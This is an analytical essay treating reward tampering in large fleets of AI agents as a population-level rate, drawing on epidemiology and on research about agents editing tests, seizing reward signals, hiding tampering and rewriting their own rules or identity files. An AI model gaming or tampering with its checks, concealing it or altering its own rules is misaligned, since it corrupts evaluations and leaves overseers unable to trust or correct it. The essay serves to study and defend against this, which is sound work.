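# Reward tampering as a population-level vulnerability

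## What reward tampering is and what a population view changes

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system interferes with the process that scores it instead of doing its task. It is a form of reward hacking, which covers every way of scoring well that the designers did not intend. Research has mostly treated both as properties of a single trained system. Developers now run such systems in very large numbers, often as thousands of copies of one original. Tampering can therefore be seen either as a defect to remove from each system or as a vulnerability of the whole population, with a rate that people can measure, lower and perhaps tolerate.

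### Scores, hacking and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try things and scoring the results. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes roughly the following loop for a language model, a program that produces text and computer code. The model receives a prompt and generates an output, a computer runs that output in an evaluation environment, and a reward function turns the result into a numerical score. The designers' intentions enter the loop only through this score. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

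The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of unit tests, short programs that check a piece of code and stand in for "the code works". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as the case where optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, which expresses what people want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This is a very strong condition. Across all stochastic policies (all rules for acting, including those that choose partly at random), two reward functions that rank policies differently can satisfy it only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a score.

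Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts customer records by date, and a test file checks the function on three short lists. One agent writes a function that sorts those three lists correctly but fails on most others. This is reward hacking, because the test ran as written but was too weak to catch the faulty function. Another agent opens the test file and changes the check so that it reports success whatever the function returns. This is reward tampering, because the score no longer depends on the function, and a better choice of lists would not have helped.

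*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes much the same distinction between "reward gaming", which exploits a badly specified reward function, and tampering, which interferes with the code, inputs or stored result of the process that computes the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likens tampering to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary.

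Papers differ on what counts as reward tampering. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a collection of examples for testing detectors, classes replacing a checking function with one that always passes as reward tampering, but puts "test modification" under evaluation gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit a poorly constrained environment, and acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy. A count that leaves out edited tests will be lower than one that includes them. For a study of rates, the wider definition is more natural. It covers interference with the reward code, the tests, or the records a grader reads, all of which break the link between the score and the work.

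### Models, agents and fleets

A model is a trained set of weights. An agent is one running copy of a model, with its own task, tools and context (the text it has in view as it works). A fleet is all the agents that a developer or operator is running, often copies of one model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar separation with slightly different labels, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a single set of OpenAI experiments in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

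In a population view of AI, the "individual" can mean an agent or a model, and the two readings lead to different remedies. Retraining a model changes every agent that later runs on the new weights, while stopping one agent does not change the thousands of others running on the same model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, finds it far from clear that all copies of a model's weights count as a single agent.

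There is some evidence for each reading. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that copies of one model tend to hold similar beliefs, so an observer can partly predict one copy from another. Evidence from the same copy usually predicts better, and sometimes much better. Copies can differ widely in whether they cheat. In experiments by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 7% of agents running on one model cheated on a faulty programming test when they worked alone, while 94% of agents with the same weights did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. A model's tampering rate therefore depends on the conditions in which it runs.

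### Two questions from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long used a distinction that fits this situation. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its incidence rate in a population. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, gives the example of villages with and without clean water. Within a village, some children may stay well because their families boil the water. Comparing villages points to the water supply as the cause, which calls for an engineering remedy.

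For tampering, the individual question is why an agent tampered with a particular test, and the population question is why a fleet of agents tampers in 2% of its tasks when another does so in 0.1% or 20%. The first answer may be in the agent's transcript, which might show that the task was impossible and the test file was editable. The second has to come from what the fleet's agents have in common, such as their weights, the rewards used in training, the permissions on test files and how the operator chooses tasks.

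Rose also argued that a cause can go undetected when everyone in a population is exposed to it. If everyone had smoked the same amount, Marmot explains, comparing them would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and investigators would need another population that smoked less. The same problem applies to the weights of a fleet running on one model. An investigator who compares the agents that tampered with those that did not can find differences of task, context and chance (the same weights can give different outputs on the same input), but not the model's own contribution, because every agent has the same weights. Finding that contribution requires a comparison with a second fleet, running on a different model under the same conditions.

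*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered the idea that instances of reward hacking have little in common, so that each is one designer's mistake, to be fixed by a better objective in that case. If so, Rose's question about rates is of little use, because it helps only to the extent that cases share causes.

### What to count, and out of how many

*Measures of Risk*, a training text in epidemiology, defines a rate as the frequency of an event in a defined population over a specified period. Incidence counts new cases during the period, while prevalence counts all cases present at a given time, old and new. The two can differ widely because prevalence also depends on how long a case lasts. An agent may need a second to alter a test and then be scored by the altered test for hours, so a fleet could have few new cases in any hour but many agents with corrupted scores.

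An exposure is a circumstance that makes tampering possible or tempting, such as an impossible task or an editable test. Susceptibility is the probability that an agent tampers, given an exposure. (Some authors use "exposed" more narrowly. For Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, it describes a session that has received a piece of another agent's unsafe work and has not yet acted on it.) The base rate is the share of a stated unit, whether attempts, sessions or agents, in which tampering occurs under stated conditions. If agents can tamper only when they meet the exposure in question, the terms fit together simply:

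base rate = share of agents exposed × susceptibility

*Measures of Risk*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses a dysentery outbreak to show how much a measure of risk depends on its denominator. In a community of 1,000 people, 18 people in 18 different households fell ill, an attack rate of 1.8% for the community as a whole. Soon afterwards, 17 of the 68 other members of those households also fell ill, so the rate among people living with a case was 25%.

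An invented example does the same for tampering. A developer runs 1,000 agents on one model for a day. Each agent works through four sessions, and in each session it makes five attempts at a task. A hundred of the agents have tests they can edit, and 20 of those agents tamper, some repeatedly.

| Unit counted | With tampering | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| Sessions | 30 | 4,000 | 0.75% |
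| Agents | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Agents with an editable test | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Models | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The same day's events can therefore give tampering rates from 0.3% to 100%. The 2% rate for all agents is the product of exposure (10% of agents had an editable test) and susceptibility (20% of those agents tampered). The developer could halve the rate by locking half of the editable tests, or by training the model until only 10% of agents with an editable test tamper. The 2% figure alone doesn't show which would be easier.

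New cases can also be counted per hour of agent time. If each agent runs for ten hours, the fleet has 20 new cases in 10,000 agent-hours, or two per thousand agent-hours. According to CDC's text, this kind of measure assumes a constant risk, so ten people followed for one year count the same as one person followed for ten. That assumption looks doubtful for agents, because Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when stuck, and an agent is more likely to be stuck in its tenth hour on a task than in its first.

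Published figures on reward hacking differ in these ways. Rogero's survey cites rates of about 80% of attempts, 63% of successful solutions and nearly 2% of recorded coding sessions. These figures come from different models doing different work, so ranking them would be meaningless. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask that a report on reward hacking state its unit of analysis, the system's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

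### Four views of the problem

On the defect view, tampering comes from a flaw in the agent or in the design of its reward, and the proper response is to find the flaw and remove it everywhere. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes this approach. It traces tampering to an incentive that reward-seeking creates and proposes designs that avoid it.

On the susceptibility view, any capable agent has some probability of tampering under a given exposure, much as any person has some probability of catching a disease. The task is then to measure the rate of tampering and lower it by changing both the exposures and the agents.

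On the shared-fault view, a fleet is one system because agents with the same weights or inputs can fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which every trading agent reads the same misleading commentary, so their errors do not average out.

In the contagion view, tampering spreads between agents through messages, shared files and visible work, so one case can cause others. Wu and colleagues describe an epidemic in which the agents' weights stay fixed and only their contexts change.

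These views are partly compatible, and a single fleet could fit all of them. They differ on four points, of which shared causes are the easiest to quantify. If 1,000 agents each tamper independently with a probability of 2% a day, the developer will see about 20 cases a day, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30. If a common trigger instead causes the whole fleet to tamper on 2% of days, the average is still 20 a day, but the developer sees no cases for weeks and then 1,000 at once.

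When tampering spreads between agents, the probability that one agent tampers depends on what other agents have done. A rate measured on agents working alone may then be far too low for agents working together, as it was in Vaid's experiments.

Anyone who proposes to manage tampering by its rate has to be able to measure that rate, but agents can hide what they do. In Anthropic's 2024 study, a model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. The researchers had built the setting and knew where to look. An operator with a live fleet often does not, so the number of cases it detects is only a lower bound on the number that occurred.

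The remaining disagreement is over acceptable harm. People who see tampering as a defect can treat every case as a fault still to be fixed, but those who see it as a susceptibility must eventually say what rate is low enough. A tolerable rate, strictly, is a base rate that a specified decision-maker accepts for a given severity of harm under stated conditions. An operator might accept 20 spoiled test results a day but refuse a 2% daily chance that the entire fleet tampers together, even though the average number of cases is the same.

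## The view that tampering is a defect to remove from every agent

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, describes in detail how designers could remove the defect. It examines when an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper, meaning that the agent can tamper and would observe a higher reward if it did. If a design makes tampering useless to the agent, the agent should stay safe however capable it becomes.

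### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The paper's main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mark causal influence, and dotted arrows show what information the agent has when it decides. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path does not prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

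Designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world. If the agent can reach the program that computes the reward, there is another path:

action → reward function → reward

Using this path is reward function tampering. It includes rewriting the program, and also steering the human feedback that trains or updates it. A further path runs through the information that the program receives:

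action → sensor → observation → reward

Here the program stays intact but works on false data. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a small grid, on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

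reward = d × (diamonds in goal area) + r × (rocks in goal area)

with intended settings of d = +1 and r = −1. By mistake, the program starts with the signs reversed, so it rewards rocks. A user standing on the grid corrects both settings when the agent passes. Two other squares flip the sign of d or r when the agent steps on them.

Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, with room for all three in the goal area. The paper derives the behaviours below, and the scores follow from these invented counts.

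| Agent | Behaviour | Reward observed per step | Reward intended per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets d and r to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that changing the function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and both squares, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function, and ignores future changes to it | Passes the user, leaves both squares alone, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

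The second and third agents use a method that the paper traces to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. When a standard agent evaluates a plan, it adds up the rewards that the program will give at each future step, whatever the program has become by then. A plan that includes rewriting the program therefore scores well. With the fix, an agent planning at step k judges every later state by the program as it stands at step k. If S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t the program's settings at that step, the change is from

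Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Rewriting the program no longer raises a plan's score, because a goal area full of rocks gets the same score under today's settings whether or not those settings change later.

As the table shows, this removes one incentive but can leave another. An agent that considers how its future settings will affect its actions has a reason to preserve its present settings, even if they are mistaken, so it walks around the user. The third agent plans as if it will always pursue its present settings, so it has no reason to avoid correction, but also no reason to protect the settings from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether accepting correction or protecting the settings matters more.

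The result also assumes, among other things, that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the program, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Judging plans by the current reward program does not protect against false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and the reward program will count them even though the agent hasn't changed the program. One remedy, which the paper credits to Hibbard (2012), is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An agent that needs to predict what it will see after the pictures come off has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This remedy works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's estimate correctly.

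Even with all of these fixes, someone still has to specify a good reward, because an agent with no incentive to tamper can still exploit a badly chosen one. The analysis also covers only the objective that the designers set, not whether a trained model ends up pursuing it. This gap matters for language models. The paper's agents plan by consulting an explicit reward function, but a deployed language model normally has no such function, only weights that past rewards have shaped, so there is no obvious place to install the fix.

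### Why a capable maximiser would tamper

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an agent whose incentive to tamper had not been removed. The agent is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. They gave it a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations, including its rewards, before it receives them.

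Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Setting the box to produce a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it earns full reward wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

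P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent tampers once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and this threshold rises to about 91% if honest work earns 0.9. The agent needs to be surer when honest work scores higher, but it will still tamper at some level of confidence unless the honest score is perfect.

Ring and Orseau found the same for an agent with a fixed goal that judges its success by its observations, and for one that tries to predict its observations, which can use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent built to gain knowledge had no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from invented observations. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can alter the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive,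 because the box already guarantees full reward and the only remaining threat is a change to the agent itself.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by asking what an agent can learn about its goal. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent. The agent's past experience is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera would test the two explanations, and the result would favour the camera, because the reward does come from there. More generally, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal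 was the reward signal itself, so the agent has an incentive to take control of the signal.

Cohen and colleagues make this argument for an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment. The argument also depends on a few further assumptions. They discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as agents that plan only for the next reward and agents that imitate people. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent without such limits "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

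If these arguments apply to real agents, no fleet has a stable susceptible minority. A weak agent may fail to tamper because it cannot find a way or is unsure that it will work. Greater capability removes both obstacles, so the susceptibility of every reward-maximising agent rises towards one. A fleet's 2% tampering rate would then mostly reflect how often its agents can find a way to tamper. A developer who accepted that rate could see it rise with the next, more capable model.

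The economic model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) includes a threshold of this kind, although for a related behaviour. It compares an AI agent to an employee whose employer can measure only some aspects of the work. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all of them, and Wang and Huang prove that it gives too little to the unmeasured ones. For example, suppose two aspects are equally valuable, the quality of each grows with the square root of effort, and the agent gives equal weight to the score and to what the employer really values. If the score covers only the first aspect and gives it its true weight, the agent puts 80% of its effort there, when an even split would be best.

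Wang and Huang then conjecture that, above some level of capability, the agent starts using part of its budget to weaken the evaluation. While the budget is small, extra effort achieves more when it goes into the work. As the budget grows, the returns on work diminish and the gains from weaker evaluation increase, until obstruction becomes worthwhile. Their proof is only partial, because it needs a condition they have not verified in general. By obstruction they mean producing output that is harder to assess, and they explicitly exclude editing the evaluator's code, so the conjectured threshold does not apply to reward tampering. The part they did prove fits poorly with the defect view, because it makes reward hacking a consequence of limited measurement, and they advise against trying to eliminate it entirely.

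### Whether training produces reward maximisers

Ring and Orseau, like Cohen and colleagues, assume an agent that maximises reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that reinforcement learning generally produces such an agent. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's weights directly. Turner argues that reward in these methods reinforces whatever computations led up to it.

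Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to spot rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns about the button, its training has given it no reason to press it. It has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making them aim at reproductive success itself.

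Turner agrees with Ring and Orseau that AIXI, an idealised agent, would seize control of its reward. The main question is whether ordinary training produces anything like AIXI. Turner later conceded that one of the essay's arguments on this point fails for language models. These models learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

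*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how far models aim at the grader's approval rather than at what their developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

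The experiment used thousands of generated fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. One copy of the model trained on these documents, and a second trained on a version with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party rewards or prefers, so neither copy could simply imitate a model in the text. Both copies then did the same tasks. The more their coding style followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was judged to be. The documents had to give users a different preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might adopt that style on the assumption that users like it too.

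Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the growing influence was specific to the grader.

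In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
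| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team also examined two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded editing the unit tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so rewarding a model for tampering seems to make it more responsive to graders in general.

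These results weaken Turner's reply, because ordinary reinforcement learning made a model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader would reward, but they do not show that the training produced a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it both finished the task and pleased the grader. The 9% figure comes closer to meeting Turner's test, since the model usually gave up a task that, according to the documents, its developers wanted finished. But a model may keep a promise without thinking about a grader, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent generally.

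The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it is about deferring to the grader, not interfering with it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of input. The premise of the capability argument is therefore true of some models to some degree, which is not enough to conclude that every capable agent will tamper whenever it can.

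### Removing the opportunity

Engineers can move the scoring process out of an agent's reach without first settling what the agent is aiming at. Atinafu and Robin Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents*, using agents that had to improve a machine-learning model. The script that computed the score was in a folder the agents could edit. The tasks were assessing credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences, and the agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B.

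The prompt asked for a better score and did not mention tampering, yet the agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of their runs. Atinafu and Cohen then computed the score from a clean copy of the evaluation code, kept outside the folder, so changes to the local script no longer affected the result and successful tampering fell to zero. The median running time rose by about 25–31%, compared with only about 2% in control runs where the agents edited nothing.

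The figure of one half needs some care because it counts any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the purpose, and pools two kinds of agent. The result for the lock is more reliable because the lock prevents the agent from writing to the code that produces the score.

A defence stops only the kind of attack it covers. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a scripted attacker that tried both to alter the evaluation and to read the held-out test data during training. Locking the evaluator stopped the first attack, but the second still succeeded in every run. Blocking access to the data did the reverse. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks.

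A developer can reduce tampering by removing opportunities, which lowers exposure, or by removing the disposition to tamper, which lowers susceptibility. Suppose two developers each run a fleet like the one in the earlier example, where 20 of the 100 agents with an editable test tampered. One locks 90 of the 100 tests, and the other retrains the model until only 2% of exposed agents tamper. Both now have two cases. Each developer then gives another 100 agents a new tool that exposes an unlocked scoring file. The first now has 110 exposed agents and about 22 cases. The second has 200 exposed agents and about four cases, provided that the effect of retraining carries over to the new tool.

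Training an agent not to tamper may not carry over to new settings. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining a reward-seeking model may teach it what the grader rewards in particular settings and leave its underlying tendency unchanged. Such a model can behave well in every test whose grading it anticipates. Isolating the reward process works whatever the agent is aiming at, although Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely against more capable agents.

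Engineers usually have to run trials to find out whether an agent is disposed to tamper, whereas they can check a lock by inspecting it. Even if the trials resemble real use, 120 runs with no tampering are compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 300 agents in an equally exposed fleet of 10,000.

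## The view that tampering is a susceptibility with a rate

Trials can put an upper bound on how often an agent tampers, but they rarely show that it never will, so developers need a way to reason about the remaining tendency. Epidemiologists do this for diseases that do not spread from person to person, such as lung cancer.

Applying this model to a fleet assumes that one agent's tampering does not lead another to tamper. It also assumes that cases are independent given the agents' circumstances, which is wrong if a shared fault makes many agents tamper together.

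### Adding up the exposures

The formula "share exposed × susceptibility" covers a single exposure. A real fleet has several, so its rate is a sum over all of them:

fleet rate = Σ (share of sessions with exposure i) × (susceptibility to exposure i)

The kinds of exposure must not overlap, so sessions with both an impossible task and an editable test form a separate kind. Sessions with no known exposure also form a separate kind, because agents may tamper there too.

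Susceptibility can vary greatly with the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports reward-hacking rates from 16.3% for one family of tasks to 82.5% for another. In the games used in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often as the game got harder.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the division down to the single query. They define a query's "elicitation probability" as the probability that a model's output for it shows a given behaviour. In the terms used here, this is the susceptibility to one particular prompt. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance that n queries produce the behaviour at least once is

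1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A query with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a behaviour will look safe in any ordinary test, but 100,000 such queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. To forecast risks at that scale, Jones and colleagues measure the probabilities for a small set of queries, take the ten highest and extrapolate their trend. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use.

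### Fixing the risky sessions or all of them

Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 sessions. In 5% of them the agent faces an impossible task with an editable test, and it tampers with a probability of 15%. In the other 95% the probability is 1%. The fleet rate is

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.75% + 0.95% = 1.7%

The relative risk, which is the risk with an exposure divided by the risk without it, is 15 here. The attributable fraction, which is the share of all cases that would disappear if the exposed sessions had only the ordinary risk, is (1.7 − 1) / 1.7, or about 41%. This interpretation holds only if the exposure causes the extra risk. If editable tests tended to come with unusually hard tasks, locking the tests might prevent less than 41% of cases.

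The exposed sessions are 15 times as risky as the rest, but they produce only 75 of the 170 cases. The other 95 come from sessions that look safe. Rose illustrated this pattern with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many of the births that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers aged 40 or over had a much higher risk but accounted for only 13% of cases.

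Rose distinguished two strategies of prevention. A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and protects them, while a population strategy tries to lower the risk for everyone. In the invented fleet they compare as follows:

| Remedy | Cases in risky sessions | Cases in other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 95 | 170 |
| Bring risky sessions down to the ordinary 1% | 5 | 95 | 100 |
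| Halve the risk in every session | 37.5 | 47.5 | 85 |

Halving the risk everywhere prevents more cases, although the risky sessions still have a 7.5% risk. The two strategies prevent the same number of cases when the general reduction is 41%, which is the attributable fraction.

The advantage depends on how the risk is distributed. If the ordinary risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the risky sessions would produce 89% of the cases. Lowering their risk to the ordinary level would leave about 10 cases, while halving the risk in every session would leave 42. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, makes the same qualification to Rose's argument, that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when most cases arise in that group.

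A public health campaign has to reach millions of people, each of whom gains little from it, and Rose thought this made people hard to motivate. Retraining a model, by contrast, affects every later session at once, but so do its side effects. Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowered cholesterol but seems to have killed more people than it saved. If retraining halved tampering in the invented fleet but made the model fail an extra 1% of its tasks, it would prevent 85 cases of tampering but cause 100 more failures.

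Rose saw protecting susceptible people as a stopgap until someone could remove the underlying cause, after which susceptibility would no longer matter. Putting the scoring process beyond the agents' reach removes the underlying cause of reward tampering. The epidemiological view and the defect view agree on this, and differ mainly over what to do about exposures that nobody has found or can remove.

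### How an average hides its cause

If 10,000 agents each run 100 sessions and tampering occurs in 1% of all sessions, every session might carry an independent 1% risk, or 1% of the agents might tamper every time while the rest never do. These two cases have the same overall rate but differ in most other ways.

| | Every session carries a 1% risk | 1% of agents always tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tampering | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
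| Agents that tamper at least once | about 6,340 | 100 |
| Agents that tamper in both of their first two sessions | about 1 | 100 |
| Variance in tampered sessions per agent | 0.99 | 99 |

In the second fleet, the developer can end the problem by stopping the 100 offenders after one session. In the first fleet, stopping every agent that tampers would eventually remove most of the fleet, and the replacements would tamper at the same rate.

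Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, describes the same ambiguity in medicine. If 1,000 patients each try a drug once and it works for 700 of them, it may work every time for 70% of patients or 70% of the time for every patient. A single trial per patient cannot distinguish between these explanations, yet researchers often assume the first and look for a gene that makes some patients respond.

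*Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial that gave 71 patients two different doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait. Senn concludes that response most likely varied from one occasion to the next and recommends testing each patient at least twice.

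Repeated runs do the same for agents. A common summary is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between the units under study:

ρ = variance between agents / (variance between agents + variance within agents)

The correlation ρ between whether an agent tampers in one session and whether it tampers in another is 0 in the first fleet and 1 in the second. If p is the overall rate, an agent that has tampered in one session will tamper in another with probability p + ρ(1 − p). At an overall rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises that probability to about 11%, so one instance of tampering would be a useful warning even though most agents that tampered once would not do so in the next session.

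Differences can be important even when the correlation is low. In the fleet with a 1.7% rate, the exposure multiplied the risk by 15 but explained only about 6% of the variance between sessions, because most exposed sessions still involved no tampering. Marmot reports a similar result for British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, although 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

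Cases can also cluster because each one makes the next more likely. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* used two surveys that followed people for years to compare three explanations for why some people suffer so many misfortunes. A model in which everyone had equal risk fitted the data badly. One with fixed differences in risk fitted much better, and one in which each event raised the risk of further events fitted best. Similarly, an agent that writes a successful trick into its notes could become more likely to tamper again, even if it started out no more susceptible than the others. A developer could detect this change by looking at the order of the agent's sessions or by clearing its notes.

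### What can be susceptible when every agent is a copy

Agents running on one model share their weights, so if they also have the same instructions, memory and task, only chance determines which of them tamper. It therefore makes less sense to call one of these agents susceptible than to call a person susceptible, because people differ in their genes and in the bodies they keep for life.

The main difficulty in applying the medical model to AI is that a fleet of agents running on one model cannot contain a minority that is inherently susceptible. If 1% of the agents tamper every time, the cause must be some other difference between those agents and the rest.

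Biology has a partial parallel. *Nonshared environment*, a paper on twin research, points out that even clones raised in identical environments turn out differently, because random processes affect their development. Such an accident can leave a lasting trait in an animal, but its effects in an agent last only as long as the agent's context or notes, so they disappear when the developer starts a new copy with an empty context.

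A "susceptible individual" in a fleet is therefore best understood as a group of sessions with something in common. Several groupings are possible, and each calls for its own comparison and remedy:

| What the sessions have in common | Comparison that would show it matters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model or version | Two models or versions, with the same tasks and instructions | Retrain or replace the model |
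| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | One model and set of tasks, with different instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
| Memory state | The same agent before and after its notes are cleared | Reset or filter the memory |
| Task | Many fresh copies on each task | Change the task or lock its tests |

The intraclass correlation can therefore measure different things. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to separate differences between configurations from noise between runs, while *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on a single task. A high value suggests that much of the variation comes from how a developer set up the agents in the first case, and from the tasks in the second.

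How often a model tampers can depend heavily on the task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems and fitted a distribution to each model's probabilities of success. The probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so a model solved most problems almost always or almost never, and its average success rate was a poor estimate for most individual problems. If tampering follows the same pattern, a 2% rate may mean that the model tampers nearly every time on a few tasks. Small changes in wording can matter as well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewriting a harmful query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

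*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent whose identity file set out its personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and rewrote its rules on compliance, without any change to its weights. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how changes to memory can make an agent differ from its copies.

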